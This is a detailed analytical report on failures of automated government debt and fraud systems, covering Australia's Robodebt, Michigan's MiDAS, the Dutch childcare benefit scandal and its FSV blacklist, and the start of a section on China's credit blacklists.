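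The comparison with the manual process is also weaker than it looks. The old investigations covered the 20,000 riskiest cases a year, while Robodebt also covered less suspicious ones. Glenn noted that these were more likely to turn out not to be debts, so the share of people cleared should have risen. It stayed at about 20%, plausibly because fewer of the wrongly flagged people managed to clear themselves.

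Glenn advised the department to test a sizeable sample and concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", but for most people that information was only an annual income total. The Royal Commission concluded that if people responded to the full scheme as they had to the pilot, 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because DHS would have averaged the income.

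### Was it the software or the policy?

Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, blame the calculation itself and treat the scheme as a warning about automated decisions. The software had many faults besides averaging. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It rarely mismatched people, but it could fail to match their employers. If a person had told Centrelink they worked for "Maccas" and the tax office had the employer's formal name, the software could treat these as two employers and count the wages twice. A Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that staff could not check the software's results against evidence that people had supplied earlier.

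The other diagnosis is that officials pushed through an unlawful policy and the software carried it out. The best evidence is that DHS applied the policy by hand in the year before the online system opened. From July 2015, compliance officers worked through 100,000 cases, no longer asking employers for records and averaging the income of people who didn't respond. They would have reached the same A$6,370 for the warehouse worker.

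Officials also had legal warnings. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security legislation, because the legislation required benefits to follow actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017. It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In 2018 outside solicitors gave the government a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials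 never had it finalised. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, as it settled a court challenge by a former student, Deanna Amato.

The second diagnosis explains more of the false debts. Even without bugs, the software would have averaged incomes, and most of the online debts were based on averaging. Automation mattered because it let DHS act on hundreds of thousands of discrepancies that it had never had the staff to investigate, and because it removed the officer who might have noticed that a claimant had been out of work. Murray and colleagues do not really disagree, since they recommend a strong culture of ethics and accountability in institutions as the remedy.

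### Did the tax office have the right to share the data?

The law lets tax officials disclose a person's records only for certain purposes, including administering social security law. The Royal Commission thought it strongly arguable that an official could not lawfully be satisfied that a disclosure served that purpose without knowing how DHS would use the records, and it doubted that the tax office knew. The protocol describing the match dated from 2004 and did not accurately describe what DHS was doing by then. A tax official told the Commission that the office had taken no specific steps to make sure that every use was lawful. The Commission concluded that there was "a serious question" whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the data, and it also saw possible breaches of privacy law.

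According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the tax office began seeking information only in late 2016, after a spike in complaints and media stories, and never received the confirmation it wanted that the Department of Human Services (DHS) was handling the data properly. DHS had also changed its own database without matching changes in the tax office's system. Dr Wurth, an expert whose findings the Commission cited, judged the programme's governance, controls and risk management inadequate.

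The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government seek legal advice on the whole process by which Services Australia and the tax office exchange data (recommendation 16.1). It also recommended that the two agencies document every step of their data-matching programmes and review the agreements and protocols behind them, as well as the forums in which their officials meet (recommendation 16.2). iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had accepted both recommendations.

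These measures would make it harder for a receiving agency to change how it uses data without telling the source agency. But they concern legality and documentation, and neither explicitly requires a test of whether the data is suitable for the receiving agency's purpose. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, however well the agencies document the exchange. Recommendation 17.1 comes closer to requiring such a test, because agencies that automate decisions would let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. An expert who saw the averaging rule could have spotted the problem.

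### Income apportionment

Payslips were supposed to correct the averaged debts, but Centrelink often made a similar mistake with them. Employers' pay periods rarely line up with benefit fortnights, so a single payslip can cover parts of two. When staff could not tell which days a person had earned the money on, they spread it evenly across both fortnights. This practice, known as income apportionment, was unlawful and went back to at least 1991.

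*Miscalculation*, Klapdor's 2025 briefing for the Australian Parliament, gives an example in which two benefit fortnights overlap with three pay periods. Based on the reported earnings, the person was due A$526.50 over the 28 days. With apportionment, this falls to A$463.80, which creates an overpayment of A$62.70. The error is much smaller than in a typical averaged debt, but it may affect far more people. The Department of Social Services estimates that apportionment could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. The full value of these debts is A$4.3 billion, though the wrong part may be far smaller.

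AAP's *Welfare debts miscalculated by federal departments* reported that Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman in 2023, said the apportionment issue was not related to Robodebt. The cause was different, because Robodebt averaged tax office data over months or a year, while apportionment divided pay across neighbouring fortnights. But both could affect the same person. Klapdor notes that many debts from the Robodebt years that staff calculated from other information, such as payslips, probably involved apportionment. Someone who used old payslips to get an averaged debt reduced may therefore have ended up with a smaller debt that was also wrong.

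The agencies learned of the apportionment problem in October 2020. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia and the Department of Social Services*, they told the office in February 2023, by which time Services Australia had identified about 100,000 potentially affected cases. Officials examined samples of old debts and found that apportionment had affected most of those involving wages, but they could recalculate only a small proportion. Most recalculations produced a lower debt, and in a few cases the government owed the person money.

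The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) compared options ranging from waiving every affected debt to recalculating them all. The government chose to make the past practice lawful retrospectively and also offer payments, and Parliament passed the law in 2025. The Royal Commission had observed that a retrospective law to permit Robodebt's averaging would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

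Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets out the payments, for which people can apply until 29 January 2027. The payment equals the debt for debts under A$200. It is A$200 for debts of A$200 to A$1,999, A$400 for debts of A$2,000 to A$4,999, and A$600 for larger debts. Because the amount depends on the size of the debt rather than the size of the mistake, nobody has to recalculate anything. A person who accepts gives up the right to sue or seek compensation over the use of apportionment in that debt. The Department of Social Services (2026) warns in a fact sheet that the payment does not cancel the debt, and Services Australia may ask the person to start repaying it again.

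### Automated cancellations

Australia has also automated decisions to stop benefits. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since 2018, jobseekers must meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs, and a computer system records failures and triggers penalties. Repeated failures can lead to cancellation of a payment. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel, so they could consider a person's circumstances first, but the agencies did not change the process to match. The Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Better data on the jobseekers would not have corrected the error, because the rules used no longer matched the law.

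The employment department had also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the framework. Deloitte's report contained errors, which the department believed came from the firm's staff using AI, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). An unnamed source said Deloitte's internal review had linked the problems to human error. The firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

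## How did Michigan's software find fraud without an investigator?

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than Robodebt, which treated unexplained income as a debt, and automated the judgement that a person had lied on purpose. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), could flag a claimant, send out questions, issue a finding of intentional fraud, add a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment and start collecting the money without any staff reviewing the case.

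The state was short of money when it ordered the system. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In March 2011 the governor signed a law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The consulting firm CSG helped the agency write the tender, which specified software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". FAST Enterprises built the system around rules that the agency supplied.

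### From a wage report to a finding of fraud

The fullest account of how MiDAS worked comes from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the evidence in a lawsuit by five claimants. Employers reported wages to the agency every quarter and could protest a former worker's claim, for instance by saying that the person had resigned. MiDAS compared what employers reported with what claimants had said, and a conflict could produce a flag. Other government bodies became involved only at the end, when the agency asked the tax authorities to withhold refunds.

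After a flag, the software issued a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. Online claimants received an email telling them to check their account, but many had stopped claiming benefits long before. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018) alleged that MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years. Teddy Broe, who collected benefits in 2013, missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Kristen Mendyk had chosen paper letters, and the agency sent hers to an address she said she had left.

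If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled it. The agency's previous form had included the facts behind the accusation and a warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The new form included neither, although CSG had advised the agency to make the accusation clearer.

Replying could also lead to a fraud finding. Some of the form's multiple-choice answers triggered one even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*, from a Detroit legal group that sued the state, cites reporting that as late as March 2020 a claimant who had made a mistake could face a fraud accusation for choosing "I needed the money". MiDAS could detect discrepancies, but the district court found that it had no programming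 to determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone. The system relied on rules to establish intent.

The claimant then received two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the other accused the claimant of misleading it or concealing information. Neither explained why the agency thought the misstatement was deliberate. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If nobody appealed, MiDAS demanded payment, then had federal and state tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

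The defence of this process is that claimants had a chance to object. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claimants' suit. It noted that the agency had sent all four remaining plaintiffs a questionnaire and two notices months or years before taking any money from them, but it did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. Notices protect only people who see them, though, and a state audit found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

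### Thirteen weeks from one figure

Unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each week, but each employer wage report covered three months. Court records confirm that the agency divided the quarterly total evenly across the weeks, the same error Australia made. CSG had recommended doing this when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings. In a 2021 opinion, also called *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the district court described the method as "falsified evidence".

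Khadija Cole received benefits from March to June 2014. On 12 February 2015, MiDAS posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account. She did not reply, and two weeks later the system found that she had committed fraud. The agency's notice listed her wages as exactly $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages assumed in each of 13 weeks | $733.45 |
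| Benefit reclaimed for each week | $362 |
| Alleged overpayment (13 × $362) | $4,706 |
| Penalty (4 × $4,706) | $18,824 |
| Total demanded | $23,530 |

The court's opinion gives the total as $24,530, but the parts add up to $1,000 less. The 13 identical wages add up to about $9,535, which is presumably what an employer had reported for the quarter.

The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was below $500 and four times if it was $500 or more. If the agency had accused Cole of a single overpaid week, it would have reclaimed $362 and added a $724 penalty, for a total of $1,086. At $362 a week, two overpaid weeks were enough to bring the fourfold penalty. By spreading her wages over the whole quarter, the agency reclaimed 13 weeks at the fourfold rate, and its demand was more than 21 times what it would have been for one week.

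Cole said she learned of the finding only in the summer of 2016, when a statement of debt came in the mail. She filed for bankruptcy that October and, before the bankruptcy case closed, signed a settlement admitting fraud. Her experience is therefore better evidence of how a debt grew than of a false accusation.

In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time. It took his tax refund the following June, while his protest was still unresolved. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been eligible for all his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money. He became the lead plaintiff in a class action that, as Carr recounts, ended in a $20 million settlement.

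By February 2014 Mendyk's bill consisted of $9,355 in alleged overpayments, $22,702 in penalties and $691.15 in interest. Over the next two and a half years the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, while several of its letters came back as undeliverable. She admitted reporting a wrong amount but said it was a mistake. In another case, the system used answers that Hyon Pak had given in September 2012 to issue four fraud findings in December 2014. According to the complaint, assessments regularly totalled between $10,000 and $50,000. Michigan's penalties are now lower. Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* lists them as 100% of the overpayment for a first fraud and 150% for a second.

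### How many findings were wrong

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, stopped the automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had earlier advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor warned the agency that an automated system was not allowed to make these decisions. The agency replied that it could find no such limit in the regulations, but then began to review its old findings.

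The best-known result is that 93% of the fraud findings the state reviewed were wrong. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), from Michigan Building Trades, a group of construction unions, reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. The state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The computer had decided these cases alone. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the agency's final results, which covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

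| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings, final count | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% figure therefore applies only to the first batch. If the final count of computer-only findings includes that batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, which is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud.

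A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to, without intending fraud. But its earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reason to doubt how much it knew about the overpayments. Of 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, 72% were of findings that relied on wages averaged over a quarter. It reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency often had difficulty getting. Without them, it could not show whether it had overpaid anyone. The reversal rate is best read as the share of fraud findings the agency could not support.

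The state auditor reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The remaining 92%, which Open Minds presented as the system's error rate, includes cases that judges modified, dismissed or sent back to the agency. It also covers only people who appealed, who may have had stronger cases than those who did not.

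Published totals of the people affected range from 20,000 to 50,000, partly because they count different things. In January 2017 the Associated Press (2017) reported that the system had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people. That fits the 20,965 reversals in the first batch, but those were cases, and one person could have several. The 34,000 false accusations are 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone.

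The agency said in May 2017 that it was reviewing about 50,000 cases involving 40,000 people. Carr gives 40,000 as the number wrongly accused, but that figure included people whose fraud findings the agency later confirmed. By August the review covered 49,910 people, again including those whose findings it upheld. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported about 44,000 reversed cases. The agency did not announce how many people these cases involved. If they had as many cases each as everyone else in the review, the number would be roughly 35,000.

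### What the investigators added

In the final figures, the error rate was 85% for cases without an investigator and 44% for cases with one. Investigators may not have caused this difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. They may have received the cases with better evidence, such as those in which an employer had answered questions. The review also covered only people whom the agency had penalised, so it left out any flag that an investigator looked at and dropped. The figures therefore cannot show how many wrong flags staff caught or how much real fraud they missed.

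The 44% shows that human involvement was not enough to make a finding reliable. Staff could decide cases themselves, but they followed the same rules as the software, including the rule that failing to respond counted as fraud. Many of their findings also relied on the same averaged wages, so their approval added no independent evidence.

CSG had proposed a larger role for staff, with examiners reviewing the decisions MiDAS recommended. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Under those conditions, examiners would have found it easier to approve a wrong finding than to reject it.

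It is also unclear how many of the decisions in the second group were really made by people. The agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the case log labeled the status changes "batch", meaning automatic, and they occurred within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In other cases an employee opened the file and the software closed it. The companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that, given this human involvement, automatic decision-making was a "myth". The district court replied that employees and software had reached the same results because the rules required those results.

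The agency's own counts changed too. In May 2017 it reported about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement and more than 20,000 decided by computer alone. Three months later it reported 22,589 cases referred to an investigator and 40,195 decided by computer. It did not explain the difference. Some cases may have moved from one group to the other, which would affect both reversal rates.

Since August 2015, staff have made all fraud decisions. The agency said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that staff investigate each case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit alleged that these staff used no more discretion than the software had. A reversal rate for the newer decisions would help settle the disagreement, but the state's review only covered decisions up to August 2015.

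## How did a suspicion of fraud travel between Dutch agencies?

Michigan's unemployment agency made its accusations alone and involved the tax authorities only to collect the money. The Dutch tax authority paid the benefits, looked for fraud and collected the debts itself, and its departments acted on one another's suspicions much as separate agencies would. Some suspicions also reached municipalities, the police and other benefit agencies. A parent with a small gap in the paperwork could lose a whole year's benefit, be listed as a suspected fraudster without knowing it, and years later be unable to settle the resulting debt.

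### Paid in advance, reclaimed in full

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. The rules date from a 2005 law covering four benefits. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the Council of State had advised the cabinet to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because it wanted the benefits department to work like a machine. Until 2011 the department's computer system was so poor that staff could check claims only after the award, sometimes five years later.

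If staff found a fault, such as a parent's failure to pay the full personal contribution, they set the year's benefit to zero and reclaimed everything paid out. The authority asked the courts to uphold this "all or nothing" method, and they did until October 2019. The inquiry concluded that for years the courts had helped to apply the law more harshly than it required.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €14,000 and the benefit covers €12,000 of it. The parent should pay the other €2,000 but pays only €1,500. The missing €500 is 1/28 of the cost, so a proportionate correction would reclaim 1/28 of the benefit, or about €429.

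| How the authority treats the missing €500 | Sum reclaimed | Monthly payment over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate correction | €429 | €18 |
| Full recovery, standard plan | €12,000 | €500 |
| Full recovery, personal plan for a parent who can spare €50 a month | €12,000 | €50 |

The example uses invented amounts but follows the actual repayment rules. The standard plan had 24 equal instalments. A parent who could not afford them could ask for a personal plan based on ability to pay. After 24 months on that plan, the collectors stopped pursuing the remaining debt, although for three years they could still deduct it from later payments to the parent. In the example, the parent would pay €1,200 in instalments under a personal plan instead of €12,000. Officials refused personal plans to parents they suspected of intent or gross negligence. If those parents missed the standard instalments,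 the authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

Late checks made the debts larger. If the parent in the example left €500 unpaid every year for five years before anyone checked, the debt would be €60,000.

### Whom the authority checked

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim rent and healthcare benefits. Under political pressure, the authority began to check more applications before paying. A risk model selected the applications using several dozen indicators, after being trained on examples of correct and incorrect ones. Staff then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for extra documents. Because an application could be incorrect through an innocent mistake as well as a lie, a high risk score could at best mean that a claim was likely to contain an error.

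One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality had been improper and discriminatory from March 2016 to October 2018 at least. Two parents with otherwise identical claims could face different chances of a check and, because any fault could cost a parent the whole year's benefit, different chances of a very large debt.

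The department had a financial reason to keep looking for fraud. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly, and its managers ran it on that basis until 2019. A second parliamentary committee, which examined fraud policy across social security, concluded in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) that such arrangements had given agencies an incentive to look for fraud even where none existed.

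Many parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement. In the summer of 2013 the authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue organisers of large-scale fraud. When the team suspected a childcare provider, the benefits department stopped payments to the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. Officials knew that this meant pursuing some law-abiding parents. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families in one such case, CAF 11.

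The social affairs ministry approved a similar project in late 2013 to drive poorly performing childminder agencies out of business. The project would stop the benefits of parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies lost their income. The proposal called these people "parents committing fraud", yet it also stated that the contracts or timesheets of most agencies contained inaccuracies. A parent could therefore be suspected of fraud when an agency had kept bad records.

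### A list that almost nobody left

The tax authority kept its suspicions in a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. The database opened in 2013 with data from an older system and closed on 27 February 2020, when the authority concluded that it broke privacy law. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021) reported that the database held the names of 270,000 people, including minors, and that a forerunner had existed since 2001.

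*Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a study by the accounting firm PwC for the tax authority, examines the consequences for the 9,084 people whom the benefits department entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. PwC rebuilt 450 case files from about ten computer systems and scaled up the results, so most of the figures are estimates.

In the benefits department, an employee judged whether a report was worth investigating before entering it. Two other departments, which dealt with private individuals and small businesses, entered every report first and judged it later. If they decided not to pursue one, they marked it closed, but colleagues could still look it up. PwC worked out where the benefits department's entries had come from:

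| Origin of the entry | Share |
|---|---|
| Suspicion from within the tax authority | 41% |
| Case the authority had already partly investigated | 11% |
| Suspicion from another public body, a company or a member of the public | 18% |
| Question about a debt settlement or personal payment plan | 14% |
| Claimant's question, objection or report of identity fraud | 6% |
| Unknown | 10% |

A suspicion could begin inside the authority with a simple comparison of records, for instance if someone deducted mortgage interest from their taxes while possibly receiving rent benefit. It could also come from outside, such as an ex-partner's tip that the children no longer lived with the claimant. Claimants who only had a question could end up in the database too, because the department also used it to manage its workload. PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), a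 draft of the same study with more case histories, describes a person who reported that someone else was claiming benefits with their login. The authority demanded the money back from the person who had reported it, and when they called again to ask why, staff entered them in FSV.

Most of the suspicions on the list had some basis. The department concluded that 64% of the people had received a benefit they were not entitled to, or too much of it, and that 13% had received the right amount. It recorded no conclusion for the other 23%. But the 64% includes people who had only been late to report a change in income. For about two-thirds of them, PwC found no case report explaining the conclusion, and many of the reports it did find had lowered the original assessment. A box marked "fraud" was ticked for 3,773 people, while the draft found that the department had concluded there was intent or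 gross negligence in about 12% of cases, or roughly 1,100 people.

Some entries relied on worse grounds than a discrepancy. DutchNews.nl's *‘Non-Western appearance’ trigger for tax office fraud listing* (2022) reported that a later investigation found staff had treated a person's appearance as a sign of risk. About 6% of the benefits department's entries mentioned sensitive details such as ethnicity, health or a criminal record. PwC's second study found such details in about 11% of entries for another group on the list, according to NL Times' *Tax authorities used nationality, physical appearance to assess fraud risk* (2022).

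About 4,500 employees could read the database in its early years. It kept no log of who had viewed, changed or copied an entry. Staff could export entries to files, and PwC found more than 25 of these files on a shared drive that the benefits department had said was clean. Departments had no common instructions, so each decided for itself what an entry meant.

Entries also led the benefits department to place 4,343 of the 9,084 people on a watch list, where they stayed for an average of 4.8 years. Normally the computer processed a new claim or a change of address at once, but for people on the watch list an employee had to check it by hand. For 3,849 people at least one such check took more than 30 days, and for 308 it took more than a year. About 400 people remained on the watch list after the department had concluded that their benefits were correct.

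An entry on one list could also be used to justify an entry on the other. Only people in FSV were supposed to go on the watch list. In 2015 an employee noticed that colleagues had put people on the watch list who were not in FSV, and asked for them to be added to FSV. Anyone who later found both entries would have seen two signs of suspicion that came from a single decision.

The department deleted the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people. Closed cases stayed visible, and entries did not expire. Most people on the list did not know about it, so they could hardly object. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office writes to 60,000 people included in anti-fraud database* (2021) reported that some learned of their entry only when the authority wrote to 60,000 of those listed in 2021.

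### How a tick blocked a debt settlement

In the clearest case of one department misreading another's data, the benefits department ticked a box in FSV marked "1x1" to signal possible fraud, and debt collectors took the tick to mean proven fraud. The tick sent any debt to a special collection team that handled cases outside the automatic process. According to the draft study, the collectors' 2014 instructions listed being in FSV as a reason to refuse a debt settlement, because fraudsters should not be rewarded by having debts forgiven.

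The legal test was whether the person had let the debt arise through intent or gross negligence. A separate test, with its own criteria, decided whether someone who had wrongly received a benefit should be fined. PwC found that staff treated the two tests as the same. From 2017 the collectors were supposed to ask the fraud team whether each person was to blame, but when busy they sometimes looked in FSV themselves and relied on the tick there.

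The benefits department ticked the box for 4,108 people, or 45% of those it listed. About 1,000 of them were refused a personal payment plan or a debt settlement. PwC thought it realistic that the tick had been the deciding factor in several of these refusals, but could not establish how many because the refusals may have had other reasons. According to the draft, the tick remained for about 100 people after an investigation had shown that their benefits were correct.

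The draft also reports that the collectors sometimes sent the fraud team lists of people who already had a "1x1" mark in the collection system, and asked the team to enter them in FSV with the same tick. A collector who later consulted FSV could then mistake the collectors' own judgement for the fraud team's.

In an amicable settlement, a person with several debts offers all creditors a partial payment, and every creditor has to agree. When the tax authority refused, the settlement failed for all the debts, and the other creditors learned of the refusal. This may have been the most damaging way the suspicion spread beyond the authority, because it reached creditors who had never seen FSV.

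One case in the draft study shows how the steps followed from one another:

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Benefits department | A parent receiving childcare benefit did not answer its requests for information, so it set the benefit to zero. The debt came to more than €100,000. |
| 2016 | Parent | Asked the collection centre for a debt settlement. |
| 2016 | Collection centre | Asked the fraud team whether the parent was to blame for the debt. Staff recorded this question in FSV. |
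| 2016 | Fraud team | Noted that the parent had never lodged an objection, and concluded that intent was "not inconceivable". It also planned to examine whether it could impose a fine. |
| After the fraud team's reply | Settlement team | Refused the settlement. |

Repaying €100,000 in 24 instalments would take almost €4,200 a month. PwC did not judge whether suspicions were correct, so the parent may have had no right to the money. But the fraud team, like the Michigan rules, relied on little besides a lack of response. The parent had not replied to the original requests, and the team then treated the lack of an objection as a further sign of guilt. Not objecting is weak evidence of guilt, because only 29% of the people on the list objected to a decision. The department upheld 36% of those objections at least in part.

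People who asked for debt help through another public body could also be left without a settlement. In October 2017 a municipality requested a settlement for a woman whose money was managed by an administrator. She had chosen this arrangement because past domestic violence and continuing threats had left her without control of her spending. The municipality sent two reminders in November, but PwC found no reply, and the municipality gave up in March 2018. The woman then applied to a court, which admitted her to the statutory debt scheme.

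### What left the tax authority

Staff also shared information directly with other organisations. For *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022), PwC searched about 300,000 emails from 18 shared mailboxes that the departments had used to receive fraud reports. It found 536 occasions on which staff had sent FSV information to outsiders, involving just over 12,000 people.

| What staff sent | Occasions | People |
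|---|---|---|
| Files exported from FSV | 4 | 11,211 |
| Information that a person was, or would be, in FSV | 343 | 576 |
| Individual reports that were also in FSV | 189 | 275 |

The total of 12,000 people overstates how many suspicions reached bodies that could act on them. It includes four exports, three to consultancies that were probably working for the authority at the time and one to an employee's private email account. Without these exports, the total is 851 people. About 90% of all the transfers went to public bodies, including municipalities, criminal justice organisations, and the national agencies that pay unemployment and disability benefits (UWV) and state pensions (SVB).

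However, the search covered only 18 mailboxes. PwC had strong indications that about 125 others were relevant, including about 45 belonging to individual employees, and it concluded that staff had shared far more than it had counted. So 851 is a minimum, and these emails don't show how much higher the true number is.

In one example from the draft study, a municipal employee wanted to brief a member of the town's executive about a childcare fraud case and asked the benefits department for the identification numbers of the residents involved. The department replied with information on the residents, selected by postcode and partly drawn from FSV. The municipality thus learned which of its residents the tax authority suspected, although it had asked about only one case.

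Municipalities also sent the fraud team files from their welfare investigators, some with sensitive details that PwC doubted were relevant to a benefit check. Another agency sent a selection of Facebook photos to show that a claimant had a partner. The fraud team did not automatically follow up such reports. But if it entered a municipality's report in FSV and then told that municipality about the entry, the municipality could mistake its own suspicion for independent confirmation.

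PwC's draft found that nobody kept track of who had received a suspicion, so the department could not tell the recipients how an investigation had ended. PwC did not investigate what the recipients did with the information, so the evidence shows that suspicions were shared, but not how often they led another agency to make an adverse decision.

The 2024 committee went further, concluding that sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores had worsened the harm to people, and that the government had long given too little attention to the consequences of sharing data on a massive scale. It saw a structural pattern in how agencies selected people for checks, which had made certain groups more likely to be suspected. It believed the conditions that led to the scandal still existed. Much of this cannot be checked against the 2020 inquiry, because its remit excluded blacklists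 and the use of nationality in risk profiles.

### Where the harm came from

Full recovery probably did the most financial damage. With proportionate corrections, the parent in the earlier example would have owed €429, and it would hardly have mattered that the authority refused a personal payment plan. Removing nationality from the risk model would have ended a form of discrimination and changed which parents the authority checked, but parents with small faults would still have owed the whole year's benefit. The group investigations would also have continued, since they did not depend on the model.

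FSV listed fewer of the affected parents than its reputation as a blacklist suggests. Judging by PwC's figures, the benefits department listed roughly 6,100 people over childcare benefit, less than a quarter of the estimated 26,000 wrongly accused parents, though other departments may have listed some of the rest. As far as PwC could tell, the risk model did not use data from FSV or add people to it. PwC called FSV one of the causes of people's problems but "not the root cause", which it said was the department's inconsistent handling of suspicions and its failure to follow its own guidelines.

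That conclusion needs some caution because the tax authority commissioned the study and PwC looked mainly at the authority's own files. It also covers only the database, not the broader practice of labelling parents as deliberate or grossly negligent, which officials could do without an FSV entry. The 2020 inquiry counted that practice among the authority's serious breaches of the rule of law, together with full recovery and the group investigations. The label closed off the main ways of reducing an existing debt, so a disputed bill could lead to years of poverty.

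The effect of sharing suspicions outside the tax authority is the hardest to estimate. The documented transfers of individual suspicions involve hundreds of people, while full recovery of benefits affected many thousands. But a municipality or another benefit agency could harm a listed person without leaving any trace in the tax authority's files, so the smaller number partly reflects where investigators looked.

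Some affected families also had children taken into care. Severe debt may have contributed, and municipalities, which are responsible for youth care, were among the bodies that received FSV data. But PwC's studies did not examine whether a suspicion of benefit fraud had ever influenced a decision to remove a child. A higher rate of removals than in the general population would not show that the authority had caused them, because families with low incomes or existing problems may have been more exposed both to large benefit debts and to child protection measures. Researchers would have to compare the affected families with others who were in similar circumstances before the authority began to pursue the affected families. Even if the two groups had the same rate, the debt could still have been decisive for a particular family.

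## What happens to errors in China's many credit blacklists?

Almost nobody on the Dutch fraud list knew about it, but China's courts publish their main blacklist online, and dozens of other bodies use it to restrict what the people on it may do. China has several blacklists and no national score for individuals, though many readers abroad have the impression that the government scores every citizen. *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (2017), by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, described a plan to rate people on everything from shopping to online speech, with low scores closing off government jobs and schools by 2020.

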